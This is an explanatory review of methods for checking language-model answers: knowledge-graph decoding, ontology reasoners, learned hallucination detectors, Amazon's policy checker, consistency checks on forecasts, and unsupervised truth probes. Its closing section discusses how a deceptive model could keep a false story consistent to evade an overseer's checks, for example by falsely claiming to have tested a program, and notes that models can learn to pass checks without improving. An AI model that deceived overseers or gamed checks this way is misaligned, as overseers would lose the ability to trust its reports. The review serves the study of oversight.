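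Blocking tokens can also produce a path to which the model gives a very low probability. Suppose the model gives 70% to "children" as the next relation and 30% to "place of birth". If the child it would name isn't in the graph, the permitted names might have a total probability of only 1%. A program that always took the most likely permitted token would choose "children" and then one of these names, although the whole path had a probability below 0.7%. A path through "place of birth" could have a probability close to 30%. Keeping ten candidates makes this mistake less likely, but a permitted path still isn't evidence of what the model believes.

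Without the block, the model contradicted itself when asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. It wrote a path that gave his birthplace as Tampa, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". With the block on, the model gave Mobile in both the path and the answer. The block removed the contradiction from the output without changing the weights that produced it.

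## Checking answers against an ontology or a graph

Blocking tokens requires control over how a model generates text. A program that checks the finished answer usually needs only the answer, so it can also be used with a closed model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, even though only Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher for factual knowledge. Such checks are still needed because a user may have no way to tell a wrong guess from a right answer.

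### From a sentence to a contradiction

Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning*, check a model's answers with HermiT, a reasoner for OWL ontologies. Their prototype is about engines, but the same steps apply to the Rome ontology. Suppose that ontology includes the axioms that Garibaldi is a person, that the capital of a country is always a city, and that no person is a city. A user asks for the capital of Italy, and the model answers "Garibaldi".

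1. The system extracts the claim that Garibaldi is the capital of Italy.
2. A mapper translates the claim into the ontology's terms, as (Italy, capital, Garibaldi).
3. The system temporarily adds this triple to the ontology and runs HermiT.
4. HermiT infers that Garibaldi is a city, which contradicts the rule that no person is a city.
5. The system puts the conflicting statements into a new prompt and asks the model to revise its answer.

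Given the rule "a capital is always a city", OWL infers that anything listed as a capital is a city, without checking whether the entry was already listed as one. Without the rule that no person is a city, HermiT would therefore conclude that Garibaldi is both and report no problem. With that rule, the same conclusion is a contradiction. *Consistency Checking of OWL Ontologies using Graph Language Models* (Mücke and Scherp, 2025) includes this pattern in a list of 14 ways an ontology can contradict itself.

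If the model answers "Milan", the answer is false but still passes, because Milan is a city and the answer breaks none of these rules. The ontology would catch the error only if it also stated that Rome is the capital, that a country has only one capital, and that Rome and Milan are different cities. Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti count a consistent answer as "validated" with respect to the ontology, which is easy to misread as "true".

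The paper's evaluation uses four statements. The system accepted that a piston can cause an oil engine to fail and that a motor can cause an electric engine to fail. It flagged the claims that a battery causes an oil engine to fail and that a battery does not cause an electric engine to fail. In the final step, the researchers simulated the language model's corrections by hand. The evaluation shows that the parts fit together, but it can't support the paper's suggestion that the system significantly improves factual accuracy.

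The mapper is also narrow. It is a simple classifier trained on template paraphrases of every statement that the ontology's terms allow, and it matches a sentence to the closest of those statements. If an answer gives the alternator as the cause, which the ontology doesn't include, the mapper has no correct statement to choose. Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti leave automatic extraction of claims from longer answers to future work.

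The ontology itself can also be wrong. A rule that batteries only affect electric engines overlooks the fact that a flat battery can stop a car with a combustion engine from starting. If the model made that correct claim, the system would still prompt it to withdraw the claim.

Checking against a large ontology is slow. The reasoner HermiT took 122 hours to check a collection of medical and biological ontologies for contradictions. Mücke and Scherp instead trained language models to recognise contradictory ontologies, and the slowest took 11 hours, including training. The best model was right 95% of the time. That is impressive for a program that draws no inferences, but it can't guarantee a correct answer as a reasoner can. It could also raise many false alarms where contradictions are rare. If one ontology in 100 were contradictory and the model were right 95% of the time on both kinds,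 about five in six of its alarms would be false.

### Unknown is not false

The claim about the battery and the oil engine raises a further puzzle. The paper gives "Battery CausesFailure some ElectricEngine" as one of its rules, which in logical notation is

$$\text{Battery} \sqsubseteq \exists\,\text{CausesFailure}.\text{ElectricEngine}.$$

This means that every battery causes a failure in at least one electric engine. It leaves open whether batteries also cause failures in oil engines. Under OWL's open-world assumption, this rule alone would therefore not make HermiT object. A contradiction requires something stronger, such as

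$$\text{Battery} \sqsubseteq \forall\,\text{CausesFailure}.\text{ElectricEngine},$$

which restricts batteries to electric engines, together with a rule that no engine is both electric and oil-powered. The paper lists the rule that separates the two kinds of engine but not the restriction on batteries, which the prototype presumably contains in some form.

A checker is likely to return "unknown" often, because graphs are incomplete. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 90 are true. The graph and its rules confirm 63 of the true claims and contradict 3 of the 10 false ones. That leaves 34 unknown, of which 27 are true and 7 false. If developers treat "unknown" as a pass, the checker will accept 7 of the 10 false claims. If they treat it as a failure, the checker will reject 37 claims, 27 of which are true. Keeping "unknown" as a separate verdict avoids both mistakes, but somebody then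 has to check the 34 claims another way.

An ontology's author can also close a particular list, for example by stating that only 20 named countries use the euro. The reasoner can then reject the claim that Sweden uses it, which it could otherwise neither confirm nor reject. But a list that was right in 2025 would also make it reject the claim that Bulgaria uses the euro, which has been true since January 2026. An outdated list therefore does more harm than a missing fact, which only leaves a true claim unconfirmed. The system would ask the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, and a model that tends to accept corrections might well do so.

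### Losing claims in translation

The reasoner's verdict applies to the translated claim, so it is only as good as the translation. Suppose a system extracts the right claim from a sentence 95% of the time, matches the names to the right entities 90% of the time, and chooses the right relation 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of claims that survive all three steps is

$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 \approx 0.77.$$

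Almost a quarter of the claims reach the reasoner in the wrong form. Only 27% of answers containing five claims would have all five translated correctly, again assuming independence. The errors probably aren't independent, since an awkward sentence is likely to cause errors at every step. The share of claims translated correctly could range from 75%, if no two errors fall on the same claim, to 90%, if the errors overlap as much as possible, so the figure that assumes independence is close to the worst case.

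For example, if the mapper mistakes Rome, Georgia, for Rome, Italy, the reasoner can give a logically valid explanation of an error that the model didn't make.

Vocabulary can be a bigger obstacle than logic. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates written requirements into formulas about what must happen over time. Several generators each propose a formula, and the system uses the differences in meaning between the formulas to guide the generators towards one result. On two carefully filtered test sets, 96.4% and 100% of its translations were correct. For driving law, the main limitation was a gap in the vocabulary of basic statements it uses to build formulas. The filtering removed 48% of the existing test data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, and a sentence whose meaning people can't agree on has no single correct translation to test for.

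One way to look for translation errors is to translate back. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett turn a statement into logic, turn the result back into ordinary language, and then formalise that version. A program tests whether the two formulas are logically equivalent. If they aren't, the system tries to find the step that went wrong and repair it. The method needs no correct translations to compare with, which is useful for material such as the two Texas legal codes they tested it on. Agreement is evidence of a faithful translation but not proof, because a system that confused the two Romes could write "Rome" when translating back and then make the same mistake again.

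### Detectors that learn from the graph

Translation is much easier if the model has to answer with an entity from the graph. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) checks answers of this kind. A system retrieves a small part of a knowledge graph around the entities in the question, and a language model chooses its answers from that part. KG-Guard estimates whether each chosen entity is wrong.

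KG-Guard estimates the probability that a model's answer is wrong, for example when the model chooses Sydney for the question "What is the capital of Australia?" It represents each entity and relation in the retrieved graph by a list of numbers that encodes its name. It marks Australia as an entity from the question and Sydney as a proposed answer, and adds a node for the question, linked to Australia. A neural network then passes information along the links twice. After the first pass, Australia's numbers also reflect the question. After the second, Sydney's numbers also reflect the question and the relation that joins Sydney to Australia. A small classifier then computes this probability from Sydney's numbers and the question's.

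The network isn't given any rules. It learns from thousands of earlier answers, labelled by whether they appear in the dataset's list of correct ones. In the main tests, Llama 4 Scout answered questions from WebQSP, CWQ and PUGG, a Polish dataset based on Wikidata. These are the F1 scores for detecting wrong answers, in per cent:

| Detector | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
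| Comparison with ten further answers from the model | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge, with the graph and the model's reasoning | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| Calling every answer wrong | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

KG-Guard's advantage in F1 is clear only on WebQSP. On CWQ and PUGG, about 72% of the answers were wrong, so flagging every answer gives a precision of 0.72, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.835. F1 is therefore a poor guide on these two datasets, and it greatly understates how well KG-Guard ranks answers. Averaged over all possible thresholds, KG-Guard's precision was roughly 94% on CWQ and 90% on PUGG, compared with 72% for flagging at random.

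Sawczyn and colleagues also returned the flagged answers to Llama 4 Scout and asked it to revise them, for up to five rounds. The F1 of its answers rose by 13.0 points on WebQSP (from 59.5% to 72.5%), 14.5 on CWQ and 14.0 on PUGG. Most of the gain came in the first round. The main results have no control in which the model gets a second try without being told which answers are suspect, so some of the gain may come from trying again. Revision can't help if the right answer is missing from the retrieved part of the graph, since the model chooses from the same entities each time.

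KG-Guard learns to detect answers that aren't on the list, so if the list leaves out a correct answer, the detector learns to flag that answer. WebQSP and CWQ are based on Freebase, which Google shut down in 2016, so for a question about who currently holds an office, both the graph and the list may be a decade out of date. The scores don't measure how many alarms would be false if the answers were checked against current facts. Each combination of answering model and retrieval method also needs its own trained detector.

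Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, also look inside the answering model. They first annotated responses from three systems that give a model retrieved triples, and found that 29.65% of the responses contained an unsupported or false statement. One question asked for a business conference sponsored by PLS Inc. The triples identified MarketMakers as a business conference, but the model chose another event with the same sponsor, Dealmakers Expo, because it sounded like one. A reasoner would probably have returned "unknown", since no triple ruled out Dealmakers Expo being a business conference.

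The detector LUCID records the model's attention to each entity and relation while it writes its answer, in every layer and attention head. It also measures how close each relation's meaning is to the question's, and feeds all this into a network that follows the graph's links, much as KG-Guard does. LUCID needs the attention scores, so outsiders can't use it with closed models.

Across nine test sets, LUCID classified between 66% and 79% of responses correctly, about 73% on average. That isn't much better than calling every response sound, which would be right about 70% of the time at the average rate of faulty responses. But accuracy understates LUCID's performance, because Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold to balance misses against false alarms. Given one faulty and one sound response, LUCID gave the faulty one the higher score in 72% to 81% of cases.

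A practical test gives better evidence that the scores are useful. Qwen2.5 7B answered every question, and the system sent only the responses that LUCID scored as risky to the much larger Qwen3 235B. On one dataset, the small model was right 69.2% of the time, the large one 77.0% and the combination 76.3%, at 35% of the large model's cost. If every question costs about the same, sending a random 35% to the large model would have given only about 72% accuracy. LUCID therefore picked out most of the questions where the large model could help.

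### Company policies as logic

Amazon sells a checker called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which translates a chatbot's whole answers into logic and compares them with a company's written policy, such as an airline's rules on refunds. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

In the first stage, which happens once per policy, a language model splits the document into passages and turns each into variables and rules. The system then merges variables that mean the same thing. Experts can inspect the rules in plain English, written by templates so that no language model can distort them. They can also test the rules on example questions, and a solver checks the rules for contradictions.

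In the second stage, several language models independently translate an answer into premises $P$ and a conclusion $C$. The system compares the translations for logical agreement and, by default, goes ahead only if all of them agree. A solver then tests the conclusion against the policy $M$:

- If $M$ and $P$ together imply $C$, the answer is valid.
- If they imply that $C$ is false, it is invalid.
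- If they imply neither, the answer is "satisfiable", meaning that it is consistent with the policy but doesn't follow from it.

The last verdict plays the same role as "unknown" in an ontology. Other verdicts are for premises that contradict the policy and for text that the system can't translate reliably.

In the paper's example, a park charges $50 for admission, or 75% of that in the low season. People over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the admission with $1 credits, sold in sets of five for $3, but using any credits caps the discount at 25%. Tax adds 10% to what the visitor spends. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot answers no.

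| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| Spent on credits and cash | $32.50 | $9.00 + $23.13 = $32.13 |
| With tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The visitor can get in by buying credits and have six cents left. ARc returned "satisfiable" and gave one case in which the chatbot's conclusion holds and one in which it fails. Two language models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well find the cheaper route, but ARc's verdict includes a counterexample that anyone can check with a calculator.

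Bayless and colleagues report a soundness above 99%. They define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions in which the system wrongly approves an answer. A checker that never approved anything would score 100%, so the figure means little without the number of correct answers it approves. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, gives both for a test with 1,131 valid statements and 558 others:

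| Checker | Valid statements approved | Others approved | Approvals that were right | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 93.2% | 99.2% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 400 | 35 | 92.0% | 97.9% |
| The same judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 92.7% | 97.1% |

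In its strictest form, ARc approved only 14.9% of the valid statements. Ten of its 179 approvals were wrong, about one in 18, so an airline employee who relied on an approval would face a much higher risk of error than "99.4% sound" suggests.

ARc was still the most cautious checker in the table. It approved 10 of the 558 statements that a checker should not approve, while the judge with extended thinking approved 49. Whether this caution is worth the correct statements ARc failed to approve depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A hospital might leave many answers unverified to avoid approving a few dangerous ones, but a shop's help desk probably wouldn't.

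Requiring agreement among the three models' translations removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals made with a single translation, but also 148 of the 317 correct ones. Models that made independent mistakes should seldom agree on a wrong translation, so the 10 remaining wrong approvals may come from misreadings the models share or from errors in the rules, which all three translations use.

An error in those rules affects every answer that depends on them, so Bayless and colleagues put a lot of effort into helping experts review them. The review has to continue after the first translation. If the park raises its price to $60 and nobody updates the rules, ARc will reject correct answers based on the new price and approve wrong ones based on the old price, with a valid proof in each case.

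## Consistency checks where the overseer does not know the answer

ARc compares a chatbot's answer with rules that a company has written and reviewed. For many questions, nobody has such a reference. No one yet knows who will win an election in 2028, and even a strong player can't reliably tell whether a superhuman chess engine has misjudged a position. An overseer (a person or trusted tool that looks for errors in an AI system) can still ask several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent with each other.

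Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a bill will pass and a 55% probability that it won't. If the model had to trade at these prices, a bettor could sell it one ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if the bill passes, and another for $0.55 that pays $1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects $1.15 and pays out $1 whatever happens, for a profit of $0.15. At least one probability must be wrong, although the calculation doesn't show which.

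### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn this idea into a general test. A rule has the form

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots),$$

where the $x_i$ are questions and $f(x_i)$ are the model's answers. For the bill, $P$ means that the second question is the negation of the first, and $Q$ means that the probabilities add up to 1. The overseer has to be able to check $P$ and $Q$ but doesn't need to know any of the right answers.

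They first tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human and scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and no possibility of castling, rotating or reflecting the board should not change its score. In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25, and in 0.09% they differed by more than 0.5. In a position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move, but its estimate fell to zero after that move was played.

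Such failures are rare, so random sampling can easily miss them. A program that repeatedly altered positions to make Leela's scores disagree found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

The language models they tested broke rules much more often. The table shows the percentage of tests with a violation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
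| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6 | 10.9 |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8 | 12.5 |
| Some quantities only rise or only fall over time | 42.0 | 16.0 |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6 | 58.8 |

The third rule covers quantities such as the men's 100-metre record, which can't get slower. The rows aren't directly comparable because they measure violations differently. For negation, a violation of 0.2 means that the two probabilities add up to 20 percentage points more or less than 1. For Bayes' rule, the measure is the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of 0.04 is enough to produce a violation of 0.2. GPT-4's high rate in the last row may partly reflect this stricter threshold.

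When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering, its failure rate fell to 2.9% on negation but rose to 17.3% on rewording and 68.6% on Bayes' rule. Each rise amounts to about five test cases, which is weak evidence of harm, but the improvement on negation clearly didn't carry over to the other rules.

They also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 real defendants, then changed each criminal record to make it better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused bail for the original record but granted it for a worse one. This failure rate is much lower than in forecasting. Fluri and colleagues suggest that descriptions with so few details make it easy to apply a simple rule, though a simple rule can be consistent and still be legally wrong.

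### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Forecasts are good for testing how useful consistency is, because the overseer eventually learns the answer. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten rules to forecasters built on eight language models, using questions that were resolved after the models' training data ended.

To compare violations of different rules, they calculate how much a bettor could be sure of winning in a market where each trade moves the price against the bettor. If the model gives probability $a$ to an event and $b$ to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

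$$V = -2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right).$$

For the bill, with $a = 0.60$ and $b = 0.55$, the profit is about 0.023, which is less than 0.15 because the price moves as the bettor trades. Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure, and 0.01 is roughly the score for 50% and 60%. The pair 89% and 1% is also ten points away from summing to 100%, but it scores 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to errors near certainty.

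By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation rule on 58% of the tests based on prediction-market questions and the rewording rule on 56%.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Always answering 50% gives 0.25, and lower is better. A positive correlation in the next table means that forecasters with fewer violations were more accurate:

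| Rule | Market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Limits on P(A and B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

More capable models may simply be better at both tasks. For comparison, the models' error rates on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. The combined consistency measure did only slightly better, although a second measure, based on how far forecasts stray from random sampling error, reached 0.85 and 0.66. The 0.92 is the highest of many correlations from a small set of forecasters, so it would probably be lower in a new sample.

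The rules about conditional probabilities may predict accuracy best because they are hard to satisfy by accident. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes three rules, including negation and rewording. It also meets the conditions they list for four more, so it passes seven of the ten. It fails both conditional rules in the table because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

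A forecaster with no knowledge of the future could satisfy all ten rules by imagining one detailed future and giving 100% to everything that happens in it and 0% to everything else.

Paleka and colleagues tried making GPT-4o mini's forecasts consistent after the fact. They generated related questions and replaced the answers with the consistent set that the bettor's trades would produce. In the bill example, 60% and 55% would become 52.6% and 47.4%. The new forecasts broke the targeted rules less often, but they weren't reliably more accurate or better at following other rules. REFLEX's solver had much the same effect on multiple-choice questions. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to pass such checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better.

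### A probe trained on consistency alone

All of these tests use a model's outputs. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) instead applies the negation rule to a model's activations, to try to find what the model believes even when its outputs contradict that belief. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs no labelled answers.

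For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS makes one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". It records the model's activations for both. To remove the obvious difference between the two endings, it subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises

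$$L = \left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2,$$

averaged over the questions. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time. With $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 for both, it is 0.25, and with 1 and 0 it is zero.

In tests by Burns and colleagues, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly and adjusting for bias towards one answer gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. For the one model this clearly affected, direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS scored 83.8%, slightly more than before. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so accuracy may have fallen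 because the prompt was unusual, not because the wrong answers led the model to give false ones.

The loss also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". In the evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate, which required knowing the right answers. They describe a way to settle this without labels, using statements joined with "and".

### Why the rule can't single out truth

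Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the CCS loss fits any yes-or-no feature as well as it fits truth. Let $h$ be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, on any basis at all. It could be 1 whenever the question contains an even number of letters. Now let the probe give $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. The loss is

$$\left[h - (1-(1-h))\right]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0 + 0 = 0.$$

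The loss can't go below zero, so by this measure the probe is as good as one that always identifies the truth. A second theorem extends the result to probes that give intermediate probabilities. For any probe and any feature, there is another probe with the same loss that classifies questions by that feature.

The proof doesn't show that CCS will find such a probe in practice. A linear probe may be unable to detect an even number of letters, and training will tend to find whichever suitable feature is most prominent in the activations, which could be truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added a distraction and tested what CCS found.

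In the simplest case, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. On the language model Chinchilla 70B, the CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes perfectly separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". When the prompts instead included a remark that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. Probes trained on the correct answers still classified the reviews well, so the activations contained the information that CCS missed.

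A subtler test used examples in which Alice, who dislikes capitalism, always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes then predicted the answers Alice would give about companies, although she had expressed no opinion on the texts in the test. Two simpler methods that ignore the negation rule were less affected. One of them finds the direction along which the activations vary most. In general, though, its predictions matched those of CCS far more than the two methods' accuracy would suggest, so the consistency rule may contribute little to CCS's success.

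Collin Burns had already suggested an answer to such objections. If only a few features behave like truth, researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are only a few. To predict internet text, it helps a model to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs may be consistent. They also acknowledge that their own probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs. In the test with her stated opinion, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

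*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalises each group separately to remove prominent distractions before the probe is trained. This could help with "Banana" and "Shed", but someone else's beliefs, if consistent, would still satisfy the same rule as the truth.

### Adding what the model expects

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, combine logical consistency with a second requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a set of statements as true or false and then trains the model on those labels. It looks for labels with a high score

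$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled statements}) - I,$$

where $y_i$ is the label for statement $x_i$, $I$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The sum measures mutual predictability, or how easily the model can infer each label from the others.

In their example, four statements compare how harmless two actions are:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
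2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

Logic requires the labels within each pair to differ, which leaves four possible labellings. Mixed labellings, such as calling honesty harmless but correct code harmful, are less predictable because the model associates the two good actions with each other. That leaves two labellings, each the reverse of the other. Both satisfy the logical constraint, but the model's existing understanding of "harmless" makes the right one more probable.

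ICM starts with a few random labels and adds or revises one label at a time. After each change, it repairs any contradictions and usually keeps the result only if the score improves.

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a Llama model trained on ICM's labels scored 90.9%, compared with 92.0% for one trained on the correct labels. The more relevant test for an overseer was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. Humans were correct about 60% of the time, while ICM reached 79.7%, close to the 80.5% from training on the correct labels.

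Removing the logical rules lowered TruthfulQA scores only moderately, but on a task of choosing the better of two chatbot replies, ICM without the rules nearly always gave every comparison the same label, which makes labels easy to predict but useless. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability is the main reason for ICM's success and that the rules serve mostly to prevent such trivial solutions. ICM also can't find a standard that the model doesn't already associate with the task. When the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance.

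Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define coherence as the probability the model gives to a whole set of answers: the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The information about which answers are right comes from the model's original training. They prove that, among methods that favour easily compressed answers, the best worst-case guarantee comes from the starting probabilities closest to those of the process that generates the correct answers. This partly answers the objection that coherent answers can be false, because ICM searches for answers that fit everything the model learned, not just answers that avoid contradiction. But the theory also implies that a false answer may be the more coherent one if the training text repeats the misconception often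 enough.

### Doubts about unsupervised elicitation

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* repeated the comparison with much simpler methods. Showing a model examples with random labels recovered between 53% and 93% of the gain from showing it correctly labelled ones. Random labels contain no information about the truth, so much of the gain probably comes from showing the model what kind of task it faces, which may explain part of ICM's success. The most useful parts of ICM were feeding the model's own predictions back as new examples and enforcing logical consistency, so logic seems to matter more here than Wen and colleagues suggest.

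In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test data are too easy. They tested CCS, several related methods and a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, under conditions an overseer might face.

The first is a feature more prominent than truth. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when a prompt mentioned that someone agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead, which is a more realistic version of "Banana" and "Shed".

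Real data are often lopsided too. For example, an overseer looking for malicious computer commands will mostly have safe ones to train on. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75 at ranking malicious commands below safe ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The methods were also about as confident on questions of political opinion, which have no factual answer, as on maths. Canavan and colleagues point out that an overseer would not notice these failures in real use, because they could not score the methods without the right answers.

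### Scoring rules by probability

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general way to state such checks. In its framework, ModelLog, an evaluator writes a logical formula about what a model should predict, and a program computes the probability that the formula holds. The calculation is the same as in LoCo-LM's semantic loss, but it is used to evaluate a model rather than train it.

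ModelLog adds a correction for chance. If $s$ is the probability that the model satisfies a formula and $s_0$ the probability when every statement has a 50% chance of being true, the score is

$$\rho = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

For example, one rule might be that if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal. If the model gives 0.8 to "dog" and 0.5 to "mammal", the rule fails with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so $s$ is 0.6. Three of the four combinations of true and false satisfy the rule, so $s_0$ is 0.75 and $\rho$ is −0.6, which means the model does worse than guessing.

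Richardson and colleagues generated tests from knowledge graphs and applied them to models with up to 14 billion weights that were not trained as chatbots. On rules like the one about dogs, larger models did worse. The smallest Gemma 3 model scored above chance on 79.7% of these tests, and the largest on 45.2%. No model scored above chance on more than 24% of the negation tests.

These figures don't show that larger models are more confused, as Richardson and colleagues caution. A model easily passes an implication test if it gives the premise a low probability, so a small model that hasn't learned that golden retrievers are dogs has an advantage. The larger Gemma models gave the specific premise a higher probability than the general conclusion. "Dog" is also a more natural word than "mammal" after "A golden retriever is a", however firmly the model represents both facts. ModelLog adjusts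 the probabilities for the number of plausible next words, but this may not fully separate what sounds natural from what is true. On the negation test, a model scores above chance only if one of the two probabilities is above 0.5 and the other is below, so a word with a low probability after both "is" and "is not" counts as a failure.

### What it costs to keep up a false story

If a rule is sound, one violation proves that at least one answer is wrong. An overseer still has to confirm that the rule applies, because two versions of a question may differ slightly in meaning, and a published forecast can change the event it predicts.

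Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one, as the example of the forecaster with one imagined future shows. A model can also believe a consistent but false story without being dishonest. After synthetic document finetuning, models defended a false result of the Kansas vote with matching details about turnout. A dishonest model could give the same answers as an honest but mistaken one.

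The best argument for consistency checks is that a false story gets harder to maintain as the overseer asks more questions. Fluri and colleagues suggest using such checks to detect lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. Paleka and colleagues likewise expect that it is difficult to pass many different checks without a consistent model of the world.

This is persuasive for careless errors and improvised lies. Suppose a lie contradicts the model's other answers in 3 of 1,000 possible checks. An overseer who picks 100 checks at random, with repeats allowed, has about a 26% chance of finding a contradiction, and with 1,000 picks the chance is about 95%. Asking each question in a separate conversation also helps, because the model can't look back at its earlier answers. But if the model also changes the other answers that conflict with the lie, no number of checks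 will find a contradiction. More capable models are presumably better at working out which answers to change.

Extra questions therefore help most when some of them concern things the overseer can verify. A model that falsely says it tested a program also has to explain why the computer's log contains no record of the test. But a false statement about why it chose one design over another may not conflict with anything the overseer can observe. None of the experiments described here measured how hard it is for a model to stay consistent while trying to deceive an overseer.
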